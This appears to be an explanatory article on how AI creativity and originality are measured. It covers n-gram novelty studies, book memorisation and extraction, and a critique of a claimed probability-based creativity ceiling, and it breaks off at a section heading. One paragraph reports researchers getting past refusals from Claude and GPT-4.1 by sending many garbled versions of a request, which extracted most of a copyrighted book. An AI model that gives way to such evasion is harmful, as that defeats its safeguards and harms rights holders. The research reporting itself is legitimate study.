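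*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) combines results for several n-gram lengths into one score, the Creativity Index. For each minimum length, the paper calculates the share of words outside any matching n-gram of at least that length, as in the last column of the table. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of minimum lengths. In the example, the sum for lengths three to six is 0 + 0.17 + 0.17 + 1, or about 1.33.

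The researchers gave ChatGPT, GPT-3, LLaMA 2 Chat and two other models the first sentence of an existing novel, poem or speech to continue, then searched 900 million web documents for text that matched the continuations. They compared the results with published books, popular modern poems and famous speeches. Before scoring these human texts, they removed web documents that copied or quoted them, because a famous speech would otherwise match itself and score zero.

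The human texts scored 52% higher than the models' in novels, 31% higher in poetry and 115% higher in speeches. Lu and colleagues also needed fewer documents to match half the words in a machine text, an average of 13 compared with 41 for a human text, counting close paraphrases as well as exact copies. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these writers are a demanding baseline, because much human writing is dull and unoriginal. The index can also be higher for reasons other than creativity. Classic literature scored 14% higher than books published in 2023, perhaps partly because older English is harder to find on the web.

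The models in this comparison are now old. GPT-4's training data included material outside the web collection, so Lu and colleagues searched for matches in text written by three other models instead. People scored 30% higher than GPT-4 on this version. But this version measures how closely GPT-4's wording matches that of other models, and models can share wording that none of them took from an existing document.

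### New wording and quality

Padmakumar and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown training data by using OLMo and Pythia, two families of models with public corpora. They also wanted a measure that would not reward nonsense. Their novelty score is the harmonic mean of originality o, the share of n-grams absent from the training data, and quality q, which GPT-4o rated:

novelty = 2oq / (o + q).

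The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while a text whose originality and quality are both 0.5 scores 0.5.

The researchers tested the models on three tasks, with 250 prompts per task. The table shows two of the tasks, writing a line of poetry and solving a practical problem with everyday objects. It gives the average quality and the share of five-token or five-word sequences that were new. The reference answers came with the prompt collections, and the researchers treated them as average human writing.

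| Text | Poetry: quality | Poetry: new 5-grams | Problems: quality | Problems: new 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 0.63 | 35.8% | 0.91 | 60.1% |
| OLMo-7B, base model | 0.39 | 41.3% | 0.46 | 52.0% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct, after post-training | 0.62 | 70.5% | 0.62 | 55.9% |

The base model's wording was about as new as that of the reference answers, but its quality was much worse. After post-training, OLMo beat the reference answers on the combined score for poetry, 0.59 to 0.36, and lost on practical problems, 0.56 to 0.73. The low originality of the reference poems may mean that some of them were in the training data themselves. (The third task, finishing short stories, has no real human baseline, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories.)

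Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 steadily increased the share of new n-grams in the base model's output. The novelty score rose at first, then fell once the loss of quality outweighed the gain in originality.

The two studies reached opposite results on post-training. Lu and colleagues found that training on human preferences lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average, while Padmakumar and colleagues found more new n-grams after post-training on all three tasks. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general web collection. This is possible, but Padmakumar and colleagues' result comes from a single pair of models. When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, the drop shrank to 9%, so much of the effect they found may have been a shift towards stock phrases.

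### How much ordinary answers copy

Overlapping n-grams can come from stock phrases, so longer matches are better evidence of copying. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 3,696 ordinary requests for text such as stories, essays and tutorials. They searched the responses for strings of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight to ten words, that also appeared on the web.

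Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the text belonged to such a string. The rate was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing, and it exceeded 27% for encyclopedia articles. Some of the strings were rare, but others were clichés such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

Long copies were much less common. About 2.5% of the answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest matches included part of a Wikipedia article about black holes and code for setting up a web server.

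The median overlap was zero for the human-written stories, explanations and film reviews that Aerni and colleagues collected for comparison. The models generally copied more than people did, but the human film reviews had an average overlap of over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same website and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

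An instruction not to reproduce existing text reduced the average overlap for Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to about 6%, though some answers still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### Memorised books

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage a very high probability after the words that come before it. For such a passage, writing the most probable text is nearly the same as copying. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that an early Llama model reproduced exactly with a probability of 0.14. The whole passage had a surprisal of only 2.8 bits, less than the average surprisal of a single token of human text under GPT-2 Large.

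Few training passages are probable enough to be extracted from a model. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing it given the preceding text. Of the Wikipedia passages they tested with OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% were extractable word for word, and 2.57% were extractable allowing for small differences.

Some popular books are exceptions. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both of which complied with the plain request.

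Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent many garbled versions of the request until one got past the safeguards. They recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised.

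Chat models can also contain text that they do not reproduce in normal use. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o summaries of scenes from 81 copyrighted books and asked it to write the scenes. It never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into the original text. The fine-tuned models also reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, sometimes over 460 words at a time.

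Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had almost none. This suggests that the models had memorised the passages during their original training and that fine-tuning made the text easier to retrieve.

Liu and colleagues report recovering up to 85–90% of some books, but this figure counts any match of five or more words, combined over 100 attempts at each scene. When the models had trained on Murakami and were tested on books by other authors, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the matched words were in passages of 50 words or more. Some books were copied far more extensively, with passages of that length making up 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output.

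Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products. But a model can memorise whole books and still write mostly new text. The corpus for OLMo 2 32B has about 130 tokens for each of the model's 32 billion adjustable numbers. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter, 130 tokens of English contain around 600 bits, while each adjustable number is typically stored in 16 bits. The model therefore cannot have memorised most of its corpus word for word. The passages it has memorised tend to occur many times in the training data, and ordinary requests seldom lead the model to reproduce them.

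### What readers find new

A phrase can be absent from a corpus and still seem unoriginal to a reader. Saakyan and colleagues asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions in passages of fiction. In the main study, half of the passages came from the *New Yorker* and half from two OLMo models, which wrote from summaries of the human passages. The researchers added a few passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both by itself and in context.

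The study collected 8,618 judgements. The researchers also scored each expression by how improbable it was under a simple model based on n-gram counts from the training data. Less probable expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but even the least probable quarter were judged not creative about 91% of the time.

A creativity rate of 9% among the most unusual expressions is low, but not unusually low, because only 7% of all the writers' judgements marked an expression as novel. The n-gram score also missed good writing made of common words. A quarter of the expressions that at least one writer considered creative had a below-average score. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", from a human story about a failing relationship. GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs" had a high score, but a writer thought it did not fit the passage.

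In the OLMo models' text, but not in the human text, more unusual wording was less likely to fit its context. Writers' odds of calling an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for the *New Yorker* authors, and about the same as for the much weaker OLMo models. This comparison is imprecise because it included only five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

The models did better against amateurs. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had 115 people rate 100 stories from an online writing forum and 100 by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. The readers did not know who had written each story. On a five-point scale, the machine stories averaged 3.18 for both novelty and originality, while the human stories averaged 3.03 for novelty and 3.13 for originality.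 These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Each story had only about two ratings. Most readers were native Italian speakers who could read the human stories in a translation by Gemini, which may have made the human and machine stories seem more alike. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary readers find machine stories obviously derivative.

Tutone and colleagues also calculated the Creativity Index, which measures matching phrases, for every story. It had almost no correlation (0.07) with the readers' ratings of creativity.

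### New ideas

Readers can also mistake an old idea for a new one, especially if it is worded differently. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For 24% of the documents, the experts found that all or much of the method came from earlier work without credit, and the researchers behind that work agreed. The figure was 36% including cases where those researchers could not be reached.

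One proposal described a "resonance graph" that matched the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a published paper, and the rest of its method matched too. In an earlier study, experts rating proposals for novelty had not noticed the source. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, did not find the original paper for any of the confirmed cases. An n-gram measure would probably have missed them as well, because the wording was different.

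The study has no human baseline, so we can't tell whether 24% is high. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume plagiarism, and experts given the same instruction might also find unacknowledged borrowing in proposals by doctoral students. The result does show that ratings from experts who are not looking for sources are weak evidence that an idea is new. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) relies on such ratings. Experts gave plans from the better AI systems an average of 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, but nobody checked the plans for plagiarism.

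Some newer measures are meant to compare content instead of wording. *GENIE* (2026) uses questions about the content of each response and compares the answers with those for a chosen group of other responses. Paraphrasing a story hardly changes its score. This method comes closer to measuring whether ideas are new, but an idea that is rare within the chosen group may still be common elsewhere.

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. *Creative Priming* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and studies only whether an idea is new to the model, because historical novelty is nearly impossible to check. Failing to find an earlier source does not prove that none exists. The paper makes an exception for problems with no known solution whose answers can be verified, such as open conjectures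 in mathematics. A correct proof of an open conjecture is strong evidence of historical novelty, and AI systems have now produced such proofs.

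## Does next-word probability put a ceiling on creativity?

Psychologists commonly define creativity as the combination of novelty and usefulness. A correct proof of an open conjecture, for example, has both. In November 2025, David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published an argument that language models can never produce work that is both very new and very useful, because they choose words by probability. The University of South Australia (2025), where Cropley works, described this as a "built-in mathematical ceiling" on their creative capacity.

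### Cropley's argument

Cropley scores a piece of work from 0 to 1 for effectiveness (usefulness or fitness for purpose) and from 0 to 1 for novelty. Multiplying the two scores gives the work's creativity, as Dolan (2025) explains in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*. A perfectly suitable cliché therefore scores close to 0, and so does highly original gibberish.

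Cropley's example also begins "The cat sat on the". "Mat" is effective because it makes sense, but it is the least novel ending because everyone expects it. "Red wrench" and "growling cloud" are novel but probably nonsensical. Cropley infers that a language model can gain effectiveness only by choosing more probable words, which makes its output less novel. If a word has probability p, its effectiveness is p and its novelty is 1 − p, so

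creativity = p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)².

A square is never negative, so the score cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. This limit holds for any word, whether or not the program uses greedy decoding. Raising the temperature would not raise the limit, because temperature only changes how often the program picks words with a given p.

Cropley then compares 0.25 with a scale of human creativity called the Four C model. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are "mini-c" (a person's own interpretations), "little-c" (everyday amateur work), "Pro-c" (professional work) and "Big-C" (legendary work). Cropley places 0.25 on the border between little-c and Pro-c. According to Dolan, Cropley also cites experiments in which AI stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work.

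The abstract of Cropley's preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, likewise puts the limit at the boundary between amateur and professional creativity. But in the university's statement, Cropley says models are "capped at the level of an average human", which is a lower ceiling because the average person is not close to professional level.

In *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis claim that language models face an "insurmountable novelty ceiling", but they give no formula for it. They write that the models work by "selecting the most probable continuation of text", and that training on human preferences pushes them further towards conventional answers. They conclude that models cannot reliably produce the surprising combinations found in real creative work, and that the resulting sameness comes from the architecture and is "not a tuning problem".

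The first step of their argument applies to greedy decoding or a search for the mode, but not to sampling, which often picks low-probability words. Their point about preference training is stronger, since post-training does tend to make answers more alike, but that effect comes from how developers train models, which they can change.

### The choice of curve

The figure of 0.25 depends on novelty falling in a straight line as probability rises. Dolan lists this as a limitation of the theory, and it is a serious one. If all we know is that more probable words are less novel, novelty could follow any falling curve from 1 to 0, and the ceiling would depend on the curve.

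| Novelty of a word with probability p | Highest possible score | Probability at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − p)² | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 1 − p | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 − p² | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 1 − p¹⁰ | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Language models look like weak amateurs under the first curve and experts under the last, even though the models are the same in every row. Comparing 0.25 with human levels of creativity would require evidence that the straight line is the right curve and that the human levels are measured in the same units.

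The formula also rates the most hackneyed ending of the cat sentence as the most creative. In the distribution used throughout, "mat" has a probability of 0.5, which gives it the highest score any word can have. "Floor" scores 0.19 and "roof" 0.11.

### A word's probability is not its effectiveness

Probability is a poor measure of effectiveness partly because it is divided among all the good options. Suppose a story reads "They called the cat", and 200 names would fit equally well as the next word. If the model splits the probability evenly among them, each name gets 0.005. The formula then rates each name as almost completely ineffective, even though any of them would work.

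High probability doesn't guarantee that text is effective either. When GPT-2 got stuck in a loop, it gave the next repetition a probability close to 1, and the text was useless. Tutone and colleagues make a similar point about perplexity, that a model can assign very high probability to its words while stating something false.

If the formula were right, we could work out how creative a text is from the probability of its words alone. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared several automatic measures of creativity across different kinds of work and found that the perplexity scores of creative and uncreative texts overlapped substantially in every kind.

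A model's judgements of quality can also differ from what it writes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) collected 1,389 very short stories, written on ten prompts by seven versions of small models, from base models to fully post-trained ones. Models at each stage also compared pairs of stories by completing a sentence saying which was more creative or better. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but hardly shifted their judgements towards predictable writing. The evidence is modest, because some of the judges failed a basic competence check under one wording of the question, but it suggests that a model's judgements of quality depend on more than how probable the words are.

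### A word is not a work

Cropley's formula scores one word at a time, and there is no obvious way to extend it to a whole story or an invention.

If effectiveness were measured by the probability of the whole text, even a great novel would score practically zero, because every long text has a tiny probability.

One could instead average the scores of the individual words. The highest-scoring text would then be one in which every word had a probability of 0.5, for example because the writer chose at random between two equally good synonyms, such as "big" and "large", at each step. The average would not measure whether the plot made sense or the idea was good.

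Novelty can also build up over a text whose words are all easy to predict. If each word in a 100-word passage has a probability of 0.9, each scores only 0.09, but the whole passage has a probability of about one in 38,000. Similarly, each step in a good mathematical argument can be obvious even though hardly anyone has reached its conclusion before.

### The same ceiling for human authors

The formula p(1 − p) does not depend on who chose the word. If a language model assigns a probability p to each word of any novel, no word can score above 0.25. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 12.38 on human web text, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.08 per token and a score of about 0.07. Human writing therefore also falls far below professional level by this standard.

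Cropley nevertheless says that a skilled writer "can occasionally produce something truly original and effective" and that a language model never will. The writer's work can score highly only if someone judges its effectiveness separately, by reading it or using it. There is no reason to judge machine work differently. Judged this way, an AI system's correct proof of an open conjecture scores close to 1 for both effectiveness and novelty.

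Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected replies to Cropley, mostly from people who run businesses. Iliya Rybchin, a consultant, objects that human creators also recombine stored patterns. His assertion about psychology may be too simple, but the formula gives no reason to reject it. James Lei, the head of a legal technology company, describes creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". Lei's objection is more useful because the person or program doing the selecting can use a standard other than probability. An idea with a 1% chance of appearing in one draft has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 drafts, and a good editor could then keep it.

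### Surprising but fitting

Cropley uses the same probability to measure both novelty and effectiveness, so the two must conflict. But novelty depends on what one compares a text with. *Creative Priming* defines novelty as a response's distance from a reference set of responses, and measures quality separately. A word can be an unusual choice and still be right for the story.

Suppose a plumber in a story has spent two pages looking for a red wrench, and the cat has refused to get up since breakfast. "The cat sat on the red wrench" now makes sense. The table gives invented probabilities for a reader who sees only the sentence and for one who knows the story. Cropley's score uses the first column of probabilities. The last column multiplies the probability given the story by the sentence's novelty to a reader who sees it alone.

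| Ending | Probability from the sentence alone | Probability given the story | Cropley's score | Fit times novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| red wrench | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.899 |
| growling cloud | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

With two distributions, the score can come arbitrarily close to 1. Probability given the story is only a stand-in for effectiveness, but a much better one than probability given the sentence alone. A language model can use it too, because it calculates each probability from everything in its context. In this story, even greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, might choose the wrench, which would surprise a reader with ordinary expectations.

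Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, propose this combination as the essence of good creative writing. They consider a writing choice X and the constraints Y that character, plot, diction and theme place on it, and measure quality by the mutual information between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of the choice for someone who doesn't know the constraints, and H(X|Y) is the entropy for someone who does. The corresponding figure for the single choice of the red wrench is log₂(0.9/0.001), or about 9.8 bits. Gibberish scores zero because it is equally improbable with or without the constraints.

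Their main example comes from the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective insults a woman in a bar, taking her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the star herself. The mistake surprises the audience, yet it is almost inevitable. The detective knows nothing about Hollywood, and earlier scenes have established that a prostitution ring sells such lookalikes and that his partner, who recognises the star but stays silent, enjoys manufacturing drama.

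Zou and Xu also argue that satisfying every constraint automatically makes a choice surprising. If each of four independent constraints rules out 80% of the options, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, survive. But the few surviving options may still be probable to a reader. The murderer's confession at the end of a formulaic mystery, for example, may satisfy every constraint and still be what everyone expected. Mathematically, H(X|Y) and H(X) can both be low, so surprise requires something besides satisfying the constraints.

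The evidence for their measure is thin. They tested it on 20 published literary passages, 12 in Chinese and eight in English, each paired with a version that a member of their own team had rewritten to be more formulaic. They measured the probability of each passage with and without the preceding text, using one small model, Qwen1.5-7B. The original had the higher mutual information in all 20 pairs. But the rewriting replaced specific details with stock phrases, which almost guarantees a weaker connection to the preceding text. We can't tell from this test whether the measure can rank two good passages by different authors, or whether it agrees with readers' judgments. The idea is enough to show what is wrong with Cropley's formula, because that takes only one possible counterexample, but it is not yet an established measure of quality.

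### Measured trade-offs

Cropley is right that originality and usefulness often conflict in practice. In *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026), six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters suggested unusual uses for everyday objects such as a brick or a paperclip, and people rated the suggestions. Among the unmodified models' answers, usefulness correlated negatively with both originality (−0.49) and surprise (−0.64).

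The correlation between novelty and effectiveness was −0.49, whereas it would be −1 if novelty were simply 1 minus effectiveness. A straight line relating the two accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in either rating, so many answers were better or worse on both than the trade-off would predict.

Schapiro and colleagues also tried to make the models more original. They increased the internal numbers in each model that were important for requests such as "Surprise me" but not for requests such as "Be precise". This raised ratings of originality and surprise by an average of 0.36 and 0.43 standard deviations, but lowered usefulness. For example, raters found one altered model's suggestion to turn a book into a giant marimba very original but not very practical. The altered models scored 15.2% higher on a combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness, but this difference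 could be due to chance. Their average accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell by about three percentage points.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares models by asking for words that are different from one another but related to a given cue. The more basic models gave the most varied but least appropriate words, while more advanced models balanced variety and appropriateness better. Random words would score highest on novelty alone, so a novelty score means little unless the words also fit the cue.

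*Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), by Lav Varshney, who later co-wrote *CreativityNeuro*, gives a more rigorous argument that such a trade-off is unavoidable. Varshney treats creativity as the recombination of existing elements and asks how novel the results can be at a given level of quality. The limit resembles a standard result in information theory about how much information a channel can carry with a given amount of a resource, such as transmission power.

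Varshney measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new work changes the distribution of existing ones. Suppose someone adds a new kind of recipe to a collection of n recipes. The relative entropy between the old distribution and the new one is log₂((n + 1)/n), which is 0.14 bits for a collection of ten recipes but only 0.0014 bits for a collection of 1,000. One new work therefore changes a young field far more than an old one, which helps explain why Varshney's limit depends on the maturity of the field.

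These theorems apply to people as well as machines because they concern the field and the standard of quality rather than the creator. They give no reason to expect the limit to fall between amateurs and professionals. They also assume that creating means recombining, and that a function can represent an audience's judgement of quality, even if the creator has to estimate that function from examples.

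Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that language models can go beyond recombination and exploration to transform a field. They concede that, in theory, an AI agent could do this by writing itself new tools, but object that a language model would still be writing those tools. Their claim doesn't rely on a score for each word, so the problems with Cropley's formula don't affect it. But it is hard to test, and they describe finding an effective test as an open and possibly unsolvable problem.

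### Quality on unusual material

Making a model's output more unusual is much easier than making unusual output good. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* also defines creativity as novelty times quality, but measures the two separately. Novelty is the share of four-word sequences that are new, and quality is either correctness or a score from a reward model. The paper sorts prompts by the rarity of both the prompts and the models' answers, then examines the quality of the answers in the rarest cases.

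A model's performance on rare material seems to be a better indicator of its creativity than its performance on common material. Researchers divided the prompts from one creative-writing test into five groups by rarity and ranked 26 models by quality within each group. They compared these rankings with one based on people's votes for creative writing, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.39 and 0.33 for the two rarest groups, but between 0.06 and 0.15 for the others. They found a similar pattern on a set of science questions. But the human ranking closely follows the models' general ability, so the result may partly reflect which models are better overall.

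They then tested methods people use to make models more creative. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four models and four tests.

| Method | Overall quality | Quality on the rarest quarter | Overall novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.506 | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Min-p sampling | 0.565 | 0.558 | 0.374 |
| Convergent-divergent prompting | 0.481 | 0.442 | 0.517 |
| Asking the model to adopt a persona | 0.442 | 0.421 | 0.484 |
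| Temperature × 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.441 | 0.495 |
| Temperature × 2 | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.610 |

Most methods raised novelty and lowered quality on rare material. Min-p sampling did the reverse, and no method improved both.

Multiplying overall quality by overall novelty gives at most 0.249, for convergent-divergent prompting. The closeness of this figure to Cropley's ceiling is a coincidence of how novelty is measured. Counting longer n-grams would give the same answers higher novelty scores and raise the product.

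All the models in this comparison had only seven or eight billion parameters, and leading commercial models showed higher quality on rare material in further checks. The trade-off therefore describes what simple adjustments do to small models and doesn't show how good a stronger model's unusual work can be.

### Comparisons on a word test

The largest comparison between models and people uses the Divergent Association Task, which involves listing ten words as different in meaning as possible. The score is the average distance in meaning between pairs of words, calculated from embeddings and multiplied by 100. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* gives "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane" as words a highly creative person might choose, and "cat", "dog" and "hamster" as a more ordinary selection.

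In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the human average, but none beat the average of the top-scoring half of people.

That second comparison is demanding. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could fall short of it and still outscore three quarters of people. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores. Schapiro and colleagues used a different sample of 9,297 people, who averaged 78.26 with a standard deviation of 6.73. A score of 85.6 would be at roughly the 86th percentile of that group, so the percentile depends a good deal on who took the test. Both figures are well above the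 40th to 50th percentile that Cropley cites.

But a list can score well even if the model gives it nearly every time. In the main comparison, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained "microscope", and more than 90% of those from the later GPT-4-turbo contained "ocean". The most common word in people's lists was "car", at 1.4%. The test scores each list separately, so it doesn't penalise this repetition. Raising GPT-4's temperature reduced the repetition and increased the score.

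The test also measures only one side of creativity, because the words don't have to be useful for anything. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that, of the tests considered, this one best predicted models' creative writing, but no single test predicted every kind of creativity, and none predicted how varied a model's output would be. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that haikus and film synopses written by humans combined more distant ideas than GPT-4's, though those writers were probably more skilled than the people who took the word test.

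### Comparisons with trained writers

Cropley's claim is about professional work, so comparisons with trained writers are more relevant. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes compete against three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Expert and lay judges compared the results without knowing their source.

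When the models worked only from instructions and examples in a prompt, experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, experts preferred the AI version in 62%. Lay judges preferred the AI version in both conditions.

Fine-tuning changes a model's next-word probabilities, but the model still generates text from them in the same way. If generating text this way kept a model below professional level, fine-tuning could not have reversed the experts' preference. That reversal also contradicts Gallotta and colleagues' claim that the blandness of machine writing is not a tuning problem.

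It is weaker evidence about originality, because the task was to imitate another author, and a model trained on all of that author's books has a large advantage. Fine-tuning on novels can also lead a model to reproduce memorised passages. A fairer test of originality would ask both sides to write in their own voices.

The results also depend on who judges. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) collected 10,920 comparisons from 28 readers with MFA training and 516 other readers with a college education. When models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers' odds of preferring the human text for quality were about eight to one, while the other readers leaned towards the AI text. The trained readers agreed moderately well with one another about quality (0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the others hardly agreed at all (0.08).

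Readers' beliefs about who wrote a story can change how they rate it. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned which were which. The words, and therefore their probabilities, stayed the same.

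## Does being trained to predict text limit what a model can do?

Cropley's ceiling concerned only creativity, but people also argue that language models cannot understand what they write, plan ahead or tell truth from falsehood because they are trained to predict text. Some infer these limits from the description of a model as a system that only predicts the next word. Others rely on a theorem or a measurement, which usually concerns one part of the process, such as the training objective, the network's architecture or the decoding method.

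### Parrots, blurry images and token predictors

The best-known description of a language model comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues warned about the costs and risks of ever larger models. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities of how words combine but without reference to meaning. They argued that the output seems coherent because readers are used to looking for an intention behind language and supply one themselves.

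The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a compressed image in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The JPEG format saves space by discarding detail from an image, and software fills the gaps with plausible guesses when someone opens the file. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT similarly keeps the gist of the web's text but loses the exact wording, so it has to reconstruct what is missing, and some of the reconstructions are false. He also thought that this blurriness makes the program look cleverer than it is, because people take a paraphrase as a sign of understanding.

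In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan considers a model that continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that a person who enters this prompt is really asking which words are likely to come next in the kind of text people write, and recommends caution in applying words like "knows" and "believes" to such a model. But Shanahan does not infer that the model must be weak. In a passage quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024), Shanahan calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" and says it is "sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems".

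Bender and colleagues make a claim about meaning, Chiang about reliability, and Shanahan about how to talk about language models, so accepting one account does not commit anyone to the others. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that parroting differs from predicting. A parrot copies sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words could, at least in principle, be sensitive to what they mean.

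### From a description to a limit

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call one common form of argument the redescription fallacy. It starts from a true but unflattering description of a system, such as "it only does linear algebra" or "it only predicts tokens", and concludes that the system lacks some ability. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers hitting strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is only neurons firing. To support the conclusion, one would also have to show that nothing fitting the description could have the ability. This objection does not show that language models understand or plan, only that the description leaves the question open.

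Producing text one token at a time does not by itself rule out any text. By the chain rule, any distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts that a brilliant mathematician would write, can be rewritten as a series of next-token distributions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, compare this to a printer, which could output a book one word at a time, in order, even though writing the book took many drafts. The equivalence ignores how much computation the probabilities would take, which may be enormous.

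Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the description "it predicts tokens" also explains too little. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain why the first can list the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. The two models had different training data, as a defender of the description could reply, but then the explanation depends on what each model learned about baseball or baking, and hardly at all on the fact that it predicts tokens.

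They compare describing a model as a token predictor to the "gene's eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only things natural selection acts on. Genes carry inherited traits, but biologists also need to refer to whole organisms to explain which genes spread. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting tokens, but explaining why the paragraph answers a question requires looking at the larger structures the model has learned.

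Their other argument is that a product's purpose can change when its makers start improving it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started to improve it for play. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redesigned it for that use. Grzankowski and colleagues think chat models are like Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable account of what chat models are for, but it doesn't show how well they answer questions or give advice, and it doesn't apply to base models.

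### What good prediction requires

A stronger reply to the limiting descriptions is that predicting a text well can require a model of whatever produced it. Suppose a training text contains "4,817 × 23 = 110,791". A predictor that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a surprisal of about 20 bits for the six digits of the answer, while one that can multiply has almost none. Training to reduce surprisal therefore rewards learning to multiply. Chiang makes the same point about compression. A program can best compress a file of a million sums by working out the rules of arithmetic, because it can then discard the answers.

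But a model won't necessarily learn something just because training rewards it. It might memorise common sums, or pick up a shortcut that works on most of the data. We have to examine models to find out how far they go beyond such shortcuts. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Researchers trained simple programs that could predict tokens two or three places ahead from the activity in the model's middle layers alone. The model had apparently prepared some of what it was going to write, even though its training scored only the next token.

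### People are worse at predicting text

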